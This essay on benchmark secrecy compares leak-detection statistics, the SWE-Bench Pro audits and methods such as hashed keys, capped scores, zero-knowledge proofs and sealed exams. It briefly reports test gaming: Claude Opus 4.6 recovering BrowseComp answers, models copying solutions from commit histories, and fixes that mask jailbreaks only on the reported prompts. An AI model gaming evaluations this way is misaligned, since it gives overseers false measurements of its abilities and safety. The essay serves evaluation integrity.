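Hiding a test's design also has drawbacks. Truong and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Ghalme and colleagues, which found that keeping a decision rule secret can make the decisions less accurate, particularly if the tester doesn't know what people believe the rule to be. They also cite Bechavod and colleagues (2022), who found that groups who pool what they know about a hidden rule can differ in how well they work it out. AI developers probably differ in the same way. A company that has had dozens of variants tested will have a much better idea of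 what scores well on a secret test than a small laboratory entering for the first time. Publishing the design at least gives both the same information.

### Different detail for different readers

Government testing bodies have begun to give advice on disclosure. The AAIMES Network is an international network on AI measurement whose ten members include Canada, the EU, Japan, Kenya, the UK and the US. Its post *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which the Canadian AI Safety Institute published in 2026, recommends that evaluators be open by default. At a minimum, they should state what the test is for, how it works, which model and settings they tested, how uncertain the result is, and any conflicts of interest. The post recommends more openness about scoring than Truong and colleagues do. It says evaluators should make clear the formula or code behind a metric, the instructions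 to human graders, and the prompt and version of any AI model used as a judge.

The post then distinguishes between three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, may get more sensitive material under controls. Developers may need detailed findings so they can fix the weaknesses evaluators discovered. The post also names three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold from the public: datasets with dangerous content, jailbreaks (methods for getting round a model's safeguards), and test items that could end up in training data.

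Providers withhold these for different reasons, and different people should see them. Hiding the fifty programs in the bug test protects the test's validity, meaning that the score still measures fault-finding. The provider mainly has to keep the programs from developers. An independent researcher could read them without harm, and the secrecy can end when the provider stops using them. Hiding a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent prevents misuse. The developer ought to see that prompt, because only the developer can fix the model, but the public shouldn't see it, even after the provider retires the test.

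Some items need both kinds of secrecy. If a provider gives a developer twenty successful jailbreaks, the developer may train the model to refuse those twenty prompts and little else. A second test with the same prompts would then make the model look much safer than it is. The provider could report ten first, test the fix with the other ten, and then report those too. This leaves some known weaknesses unfixed for a while, so it suits a model that isn't yet on sale.

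A provider shouldn't be able to use the risk of misuse as an excuse for publishing nothing. The AAIMES Network wants evaluators with dangerous datasets to explain how they wrote and checked the questions, and to offer summary data and perhaps invented examples. For a test on chemical weapons, the provider could say how many chemists reviewed each question and how often they disagreed about the answer, which would help readers judge the test without helping anyone make a weapon.

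*Best Practice*, the longer guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators using someone else's test read the items themselves where possible. It also says that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk of contamination. When a test is private, evaluators can read the items only if the provider gives them access as trusted readers.

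### How many items to hold back

The AAIMES Network also proposes that providers never release a benchmark in full, so that they can check for leaks by comparing scores on the public and held-out items. The post calls the right amount to withhold an open question, but says that withholding only a little won't achieve much because developers can use the released items to generate more training data.

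Some arithmetic helps here. Suppose a model scores p₁ on n₁ public items and p₂ on n₂ held-out items. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

The leak in the earlier example raised a score from 50% to 59%. With 500 public items and 100 held-out ones, the standard error of that nine-point gap is 5.5 points, so the gap is only about 1.6 standard errors. If nothing had leaked, chance would still produce a gap that large about one time in ten. With 500 items in each set, the standard error falls to 3.1 points and the gap is about 2.9 standard errors, which chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

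Scores also vary from sample to sample, so a leak that inflates scores by nine points won't always produce a nine-point gap. If the provider flags a leak when the gap exceeds about two standard errors, it will catch this one 38% of the time with 100 held-out items and 82% with 500. For a fixed number of items, an even split between disclosed and held-out items works best. Dividing 600 items into 300 and 300 instead of 500 and 100 raises the nine-point gap from 1.6 to 2.2 standard errors.

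Small leaks are much harder to catch. If the inflation is five points and there are 500 public items, the provider will miss it about 39% of the time even with unlimited held-out items, because the public score is too noisy. The gap between the public and held-out scores also understates the inflation if the leak helps with the held-out items. The gap of three to six points in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments would be only one to two standard errors with 500 items in each set.

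How much of a test to disclose depends on what the held-out items are for, as two coding benchmarks show. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) has 731 public tasks and holds out another 858 to test for overfitting. The difference between public and held-out scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a nine-point gap caused by a leak would be obvious. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private. Comparing scores on those with scores on the 24 public tasks would be nearly useless as a check for leaks, since the difference has a standard error of almost 12 points. But the split is sensible if the private tasks supply the main score and the public ones serve as samples, because a score on 76 tasks has a standard error of at most 5.7 points.

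All of this assumes the two sets are equally hard, an assumption that is safest if the provider assigns items to them at random. SWE-Bench Pro's held-out tasks come from different software projects than its public ones, so a gap in scores could mean one group of projects is harder. The provider can check by testing a model whose training ended before the public tasks appeared. If that model shows the same gap, a leak isn't the cause. Models also tend to pass or fail tasks from the same project together, which makes the true standard error larger than the formula gives.

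An evaluator that adjusts its prompts to bring out a model's best work needs still more items. *Best Practice* suggests using 70–80% of the items for these adjustments and only the remaining 20–30% for the reported score, which would be 100 to 150 items out of 500. If the evaluator used the same items for both, it might choose a prompt that happens to suit those questions.

The bug test is too small to split into public and private parts. With only twenty-five programs in each half, the gap between a model's scores on the two halves would have a standard error of 14 points. The provider would do better to keep all fifty programs private and write a few new ones as public samples.

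### What inspection found in SWE-Bench Pro

The strongest argument against secret tests is that outsiders can't find their mistakes. SWE-Bench Pro suggests how many there may be. Its makers took tasks from the history of software projects, as SWE-bench had done, and described all 1,865 as "human-verified". They cleaned up the tests by hand and added requirements to the task descriptions to specify what the tests check. In February 2026, after auditing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement.

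A LessWrong post published the next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reviewed 100 random public tasks with help from Claude and found many whose tests barely examined the feature in question. In one, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. In another, the original programmers had written an "is not one of" check that behaved like "is one of", and the benchmark had copied their faulty tests, so a model that did what the task asked would fail. A commenter who had examined the whole public set estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable, and had reported the problem to the maintainers without getting a reply.

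OpenAI carried out its own audit more than four months later, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each of these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers did not review the other 445 tasks, so any faults in those remain uncounted.

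The broken tasks had tests that demanded unstated details, descriptions that left out requirements, tests that let incomplete work pass, or instructions that pointed the model in the wrong direction. Such faults can raise or lower scores. In eight months, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70%, so the top model must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests can explain only part of this, since the engineers most often chose that fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. The model presumably passed the other broken tasks by guessing or remembering details missing from the descriptions.

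Outsiders could find these faults because 731 tasks were public. They can't inspect the 858 held-out tasks, which the makers designed to mirror the public ones. If the error rate is the same, about 257 of the held-out tasks are broken too. Publishing tasks has risks, but keeping them private wouldn't have prevented the copying described in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The article reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. A private task with the same history attached has the same loophole.

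Finding faults on this scale doesn't require full publication. If 30% of a secret test's items are broken, an outsider who reads just ten random ones has a 97% chance of seeing at least one broken item. Reading fifty would give an estimate of the error rate with a standard error of about 6.5 points. Recognising a broken item is the hard part. OpenAI's engineers and its agents agreed on the type of fault in only 74% of the cases that the agents had categorised, and SWE-Bench Pro's makers had checked the tasks themselves before publishing them. An inspector therefore needs to be skilled as well as independent, and to see the scorer and some model answers as well as the questions.

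### Results that nobody repeats

Nobody can repeat the results of a secret test, which critics also object to, but hardly anyone repeats the results of public tests either. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a score. And 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the form of the prompt.

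When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These were probably popular benchmarks, so the figure may not apply to others, but it suggests some caution about scores that only one organisation has reported.

Much of the problem therefore comes from missing settings, which a provider can publish at little risk even if it keeps the test secret. A developer can't learn anything about the questions from the temperature, token limit or model version. Readers can use these settings to judge whether two scores are comparable, and a trusted body with access to the questions can use them to rerun the test.

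### Providers with clients

Secrecy also makes it harder to notice when a provider favours its customers. Scale AI sells training data to developers and ranks their models. Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, argue that such a company has a financial reason to write tests that suit its clients. (Maini also worked for DatologyAI, a data company, so the critics have commercial interests too.) They add that bias can arise even if everyone is honest, because the same experts may write the training data and judge the test, and a model trained on their answers will produce the kind they like.

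They simulated this with AI models in place of the experts. They trained one copy of a small Mistral model on 10,000 answers by GPT-4o and another on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to the same questions. GPT-4o and Claude then each compared the two copies' responses to about 800 new prompts. GPT-4o chose the copy trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude chose that copy only 39.1% of the time. Changing the judge from GPT-4o to Claude lowered that copy's score by almost 12 percentage points, from roughly a tie to a clear loss.

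Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude by dividing the same 93 judgements by different totals. The difference therefore doesn't reflect how the two judges work, although Bansal and Maini suggest it may. With only two judges, the experiment can't show which one is biased. Claude may favour its own style, or its copy may be better and GPT-4o may be overlooking that. Human experts vary more among themselves than one AI model does, so the effect in a real company could well be smaller.

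A public test can have biased judges too, but anyone can collect the answers and have someone else grade them. For a secret test, the provider has to arrange the regrading itself, for example by giving a sample of answers to graders who have never written training data for any of the developers. Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement", and the AAIMES Network asks them to disclose their relationship with the developer. Such a statement is easy to produce and reveals nothing about the questions. It gives readers a reason to be careful, but they can't use it to work out how far off the client's score is.

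### Audits, accreditation and retired items

If the public can't inspect a test, someone else must, such as an auditor who reads a sample of the items, regrades some answers and compares the published score with the provider's records. These checks directly address errors and favouritism. Judging by the SWE-Bench Pro figures, even a small audit would probably expose a badly flawed test. However, the auditor is another person who could leak the items, and if the provider chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a conflict of interest too.

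Accreditation, which Bucknall and colleagues suggested as a way to oversee evaluators, checks the organisation rather than each test. An accreditation body could require a provider to keep its sales staff apart from its testers, store its items securely and have people review each question. These requirements are reasonable, but human review can miss faults. People reviewed the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and about 30% of the public ones were still broken. Accreditation could confirm that a review took place without showing that it worked, so it can't replace reading some of the items.

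Publishing test items when they are retired lets everyone inspect them, but only after a delay. Suppose a provider has 500 secret tasks and each year publishes 100 of them, chosen at random, and writes 100 new ones. Outsiders can then estimate the share of broken tasks to within about five percentage points, and the provider can correct old scores if that share is high. The retired tasks are also a good check for leaks. The provider knows how hard they are compared with the rest because it tested earlier models on them while they were secret. If newer models do unusually well on the retired tasks, they have probably trained on them.

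Publishing retired tasks teaches developers what the test is like. This is a stronger objection if the test ran in a secure enclave or on the provider's own computers, because developers would be seeing the tasks for the first time. If the provider ran the test through APIs, the companies it tested have already received every task, so publishing old ones mostly helps their competitors and outside researchers catch up.

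A yearly release also comes too late for some decisions. A customer may have signed a contract for a model because of a faulty score, months before anyone could see the fault. Providers can't publish retired questions about weapons or working jailbreaks, so tests of dangerous abilities will always depend on auditors or government bodies.

### The EU's reproducibility requirement

European rules already rely on this kind of restricted inspection. The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires model evaluations to be reproducible, meaning that others could get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. The European Commission says this chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

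Developers can meet the requirement without publishing a test. They can show reproducibility by "securely releasing to the AI Office adequate amounts" of evaluation data and code, along with documentation of the methods, or by pointing to a successful repetition by an independent third party. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) had proposed a similar secure release in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*. They also accepted that reproducibility might not suit every kind of evaluation, and would have let evaluators omit it if they justified doing so. The code doesn't include that exception, but "adequate" is vague enough that a developer could argue a small sample of items is sufficient.

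The code also has developers promise not to store or analyse the inputs or outputs of test runs in the independent evaluations it requires, unless the evaluators give "express permission". A developer that normally keeps every prompt for 30 days would have to ask first. The rule applies to evaluations of severe risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so it wouldn't protect the questions in an ordinary public ranking.

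An evaluator still can't see whether the developer has deleted the test prompts, but it would no longer be the only party with an interest in knowing. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says the AI Office can enforce the underlying rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones.

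## Ways to publish a test without giving its answers away

If a provider wants outsiders to run its test, it normally has to give them the answer key so they can mark the replies. Scrambling the key doesn't help much when the means of unscrambling it are also public. Claude Opus 4.6 used such public means to recover the answers to BrowseComp. *QuArch* (2025), a test on computer architecture, keeps its solutions in encrypted files that the scoring software decrypts only in memory. This keeps web crawlers from picking up readable answers, but a determined user could presumably decrypt the files the same way the software does, so the makers also hold back a private set of questions.

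Other methods change what the provider publishes, or when.

### Hashed answers

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the questions in full but replacing each answer with its hash, a short string computed from the answer. Anyone can compute the hash of an answer, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the answer from its hash, other than guessing. Even a change in capitalization produces a different hash. With the widely used function SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A tester hashes the model's answer and marks it right if the result matches the published hash.

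Bricman had dangerous subjects in mind, such as bioterrorism, where a readable answer key would help an attacker. Several experts each write questions, hash their answers, and send the questions and hashes to an auditor. The auditor passes the questions to the other experts, who send back hashes of their own answers, so nobody has to show the auditor a readable answer. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered or for which the hashes don't match, and publishes the rest.

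Hashing works only if every expert writes the answer in exactly the same way. Two chemists who answer "acetone" and "propan-2-one" have named the same substance, but their hashes won't match. Bricman suggests asking for a standard name or a SMILES string, which describes a molecule in text. But CC(=O)C and CC(C)=O are both valid SMILES strings for acetone, so the question writer also has to specify which standard form to use. Hashing can't mark an essay or a repaired program, because either can be correct in many different forms.

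The answer must also be hard to guess. If a question has four options, anyone can hash them all and see which one matches. Similarly, if each program in the bug test has 40 lines, 40 hashes are enough to find the faulty one. To slow down such guessing, Bricman proposes a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute on one processor core. Experts also mix the question's text into each hash, so an attacker has to start again for every question.

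This raises the time needed to crack a four-option question to four minutes. Trying a list of 10,000 chemical names would take a week on one core, but only ten minutes on a thousand cores. A language model can also put the most likely names first. If the right one is among its first 100 guesses, a single core will find it in less than two hours. The slow hashing also delays honest testers, who need about 17 hours on one core to mark 1,000 answers.

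Even if nobody cracks the answers, readers have to trust the developer to report its score truthfully. The developer can run the test as often as it likes, and it could claim that its model failed a bioweapons test when the model had passed. Bricman accepts that the method is useful only to people who want to know what their own models can do. The questions are also public, so they may draw attention to dangerous topics. Bricman suggests hiding the sensitive questions among less sensitive ones, but if only a tenth of the questions are sensitive, a model could score 90% without answering any of the sensitive ones.

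### Capped scores

In *CapBencher*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, the provider writes questions that each have several correct answers. It publishes a readable key containing one answer per question, picked at random, and keeps the others secret. For the bug test, it could plant two faulty lines in every program, ask the model to name one, and toss a coin to decide which line number goes into the key. A maths question could ask the model to add either 1 or 2 to the solution.

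A model that finds every fault will still score only 50% on average, even if it always names the first one it finds, because it can't predict how the coins landed. So a model that scores well above 50% has probably had access to the answer key.

On 200 items, the standard error of a 50% score is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or about 3.5 points. A score of 60% is about 2.8 standard errors above the 50% cap, and a perfect model would score that high by luck only about three times in a thousand. A provider that checks many models should require a larger gap, because the chance of at least one false alarm among 50 perfect models could reach about 13%.

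In the paper's experiments, the method accurately detected overfitting to the test across a range of benchmarks, models and training methods. However, the alarm depends on the total score, so a weaker model can stay below the cap despite a large leak. In the earlier example, a model with a true ability of 50% had memorised a fifth of the items and got 95% of those right. On the capped test it would score 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 95%, or 39%. That is well above the 25% it would score without the leak, but too low to set off the alarm. To reach 57%, two standard errors above the cap, the model would have to memorise nearly half the key.

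A provider that sees the replies can run a more sensitive check, because it knows both correct answers. It can take only the replies that name a real fault and calculate what share match the key. For an honest model, that should be about half, whatever its ability. With this leak and 200 items, the model would on average name a real fault 118 times and match the key in 78 of those, which is 3.5 standard errors above the expected 59.

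Neither check catches every leak. If someone posts both faulty lines for every program, a model that trains on the post will learn the faults but not the coin tosses, so its score will rise towards 50% without going above it. A developer that knows about the cap can also keep its model's score just below it. Readers have to trust that the provider tossed the coins fairly and checked that both answers are right. If the coin picked the first faulty line 60% of the time, a model that found every fault without cheating and always named the first one would average 60%. If one of a program's two planted lines isn't really faulty, the key for that program has a 50% chance of being wrong.

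According to *CapBencher*'s lay summary, the modified benchmark still ranks models in the same order. That should be true on average, but the ranking becomes much noisier. Two models that would have scored 80% and 90% now score 40% and 45%. By a rough calculation, the provider would need about eight times as many items to tell them apart with the same confidence.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

*P^4Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, also from ICML 2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs to let a provider publish its problems while the answers stay private. The developer runs its model on a problem and publishes a proof that the answer is correct instead of the answer itself. Anyone can check the proof, and no answer appears online for a later model to memorise.

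They tried this on two kinds of mathematical problem. In Boolean satisfiability, the model gets a logical formula and has to set each variable to true or false so that the whole formula is true. In a discrete logarithm problem, it has to find a hidden exponent. In a tiny example, it would have to find x such that 3ˣ leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17. The answer is 4, because 3⁴ is 81, which is 4 × 17 + 13.

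Both kinds of problem can be very hard to solve, but checking an answer takes only a short, fixed calculation. Zhao and colleagues turn that calculation into a zk-SNARK, a type of zero-knowledge proof that is quick to verify. The provider doesn't need an answer key, which could contain mistakes. But the method doesn't suit essays or medical diagnoses, because nobody can write an exact calculation to judge whether they are good.

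Zhao and colleagues report that the test could distinguish between leading models and that making and checking the proofs was practical. But the proof shows only that the developer has a correct answer, not that its model found it. The developer could have used ordinary software, which solves many satisfiability problems well, or let the model try a thousand times.

To rule out the use of other software, the developer would have to prove that a particular model produced the answer. Bricman hoped that such proofs might one day certify scores on hashed tests. But each proof has to cover every step of the model's calculation, which is far more work than checking one answer. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze, cites a preprint's figure of 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one processor core. At that rate, proving one 1,000-token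 reply would take about 42 hours, and fifty would take almost three months.

*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately. Its proofs are small, about 83 kilobytes for a 12-layer model, but the largest complete layer it measured was 128 numbers wide, compared with 768 in the smallest version of GPT-2. The developer also still reads every question, because the proof hides nothing from it. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tries to reduce the computation by scoring a saved version of a model with a formula like those used in training. An auditor can then accept or reject a claim about the model without seeing its weights.

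*Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that proving a full run of the largest models would cost orders of magnitude more than is commercially viable. The start-up Attestable says it has solved this problem. According to noze, Attestable's early results come from a single H100 processor, and its system currently handles at most 16,000 tokens.

### Sealed exams

A provider can also keep the whole test secret until every model has taken it, and then publish everything. Cruz and Aji (2026) propose a procedure for this in *LLM Olympiad*.

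1. The organisers publish the rules, including the input format, time limits and scoring policy, but not the kinds of task.
2. They collect tasks from outside authors, who can't enter models in the same round. They put the tasks and scoring code into an encrypted archive and publish its hash.
3. Developers hand over their models, or commit to a fixed version behind an API, before they see any tasks.
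4. The organisers run every entry with the same software and limits.
5. They publish the scores, followed two to four weeks later by the tasks and the code.

If the organisers replaced a question after seeing the scores, the archive would no longer match the published hash. Rajore and colleagues use the same kind of commitment to show that a provider ran the test it had shown to an auditor. Encrypting the archive before hashing it stops outsiders from checking guesses about its contents. The hash can't show that the questions are good or that nobody saw them early.

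Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, argue that a question counts as leaked as soon as anyone posts it online or sends it to a model. They therefore want to test all models at once, then use new questions next time. They would give up the ability to rerun exactly the same test in return for scores that are harder to inflate. (They wrote the paper at Kaggle, which runs such competitions.)

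Some competitions go further and collect the questions after the deadline. The Konwinski Prize froze its entries for three months and then tested them on software problems that people had reported in the meantime, so no developer could have trained on them. But withheld answers can still leak. In a Kaggle competition to find artificial signals in radio-telescope data, the organisers had processed the files in order of their labels, so the timestamps gave away the answers.

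Mathematicians have already held something close to a sealed exam. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten problems from their own unpublished research in *First Proof*. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released them about a week later. Participants ran their own systems, and OpenAI wrote in *First Proof submissions* that for some problems it presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". In the next round, *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every system themselves and allowed one attempt per problem with no human help.

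Even the organisers found it difficult to keep the problems secret, because they wanted to know in advance whether current models could solve them. In the first round, they tried candidate problems on commercial models, knowing that Google would keep the prompts for three days and OpenAI for 30. In the second, they used only models available with zero data retention, so they couldn't try ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the systems they later tested.

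In its third round, First Proof (2026) tested five systems between 2 and 5 October and published the problems, solutions, reviews and logs on 14 October. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil, a system that academics had built mainly around GPT-6 Astra, solved nine. A system built on Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, solved none. The systems used commercial models through APIs, so the models' developers received the problems. This hardly mattered, because the organisers finished testing within four days and never had to reuse the problems.

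With only ten problems, though, a score of seven has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, so the gap between seven and nine could easily be luck. An unpublished problem can also resemble published work. In the second round, three systems solved a geometry problem by adapting its author's earlier proof of a related result, and one followed that proof line by line in places.

With commercial models, the provider could also swap in a different version, since the organisers can't see what runs behind an API. Cruz and Aji would report these models' results separately, as weaker evidence than results from models the organisers run themselves.

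Once the organisers release a test, anyone can rerun it, but later scores are weaker evidence. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports a run of another system on the third-round problems, offline and without the problem authors' notes. The solutions were already public, so readers have to trust that none of them reached the system.

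Cruz and Aji would also keep a small bank of unreleased problems for later rounds. The organisers would then have to withhold the logs for those problems too, because models repeat the questions in their reasoning. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes a check of a project's stored outputs that found 5,669 fragments matching protected questions, although the project had never stored the prompts.

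### The cost of new questions

Each round of a sealed exam uses up its questions. In the first round, Abouzaid and colleagues estimated that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable problems a year, and they tried about 20 problems to get their ten. In the third round, thirty reviewers met for two days to grade the solutions. Even at $500 a day each, their roughly 60 days of work would be worth $30,000, whereas running GPT-6 Astra on all ten problems cost $36 and running ProofCouncil cost $1,888.

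Software can mark some tasks far more cheaply. For a first event, Cruz and Aji suggest five to ten tasks with 100 to 500 questions each, preferably scored automatically. Even so, their schedule takes 13 to 18 weeks from the call for tasks to the end of testing, which is too long for a developer that needs a result before next month's release.

The other methods need fewer new questions. A short program can easily generate fresh satisfiability or logarithm problems. The provider of a capped test can toss the coins again and publish a new key for the same questions, but if each question has two answers, the old and new keys together will reveal both answers to about half of the questions. A hashed test can stay in use until somebody cracks the answers, but the provider may never find out that this has happened.

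### How the methods compare

| | Hashed answers | Capped scores | Zero-knowledge proofs of answers | Sealed exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | Harder if the answers are hard to guess | Detectable, mainly in strong models | Harder, as answers stay private and new problems are cheap | Very hard before release, easy afterwards |
| Repeated attempts | Unlimited | Unlimited, but may set off the alarm | Unlimited | One frozen entry |
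| Public checking | Anyone can mark replies, but not inspect the key | Anyone can mark replies, but not see every correct answer | Anyone can confirm an answer, but not who found it | Anyone can inspect everything after release |
| Hazardous subjects | Hides the answers but not the questions | Unsuitable, as the key contains real answers | Unsuitable for most, as few have exactly checkable answers | Possible if only trusted bodies see the released test |
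| Long agent tasks | Only if the task ends in one exact answer | Only if the task has several valid results | Impractical for most tasks | Suitable if the organisers control the tools and environment |

A sealed exam gives the strongest evidence for comparing leading models, if it has enough questions. Hashing is better when companies privately check their own models for dangerous knowledge and nobody has to believe a published score. Capping suits a public test that many people will run, as long as it has thousands of questions and readers don't treat a score below the cap as proof that nothing leaked.

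Agent tasks are difficult to publish under any of these methods because the answer is often in the files the agent works on. In a cybersecurity test that asks for a hidden piece of text, anyone who downloads the task can search the files for that text. Publishing only a hash of the answer doesn't prevent this, even if the text is long and random enough to make the hash practically impossible to crack. The provider would have to run the part of the test that contains the text on its own machines.

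A provider can publish a fingerprint with almost no effort and without releasing the test to the public. The provider of the bug test could publish the hash of an encrypted archive of its fifty programs today. An auditor who later received the archive and its key could confirm that the provider hadn't changed the programs since.
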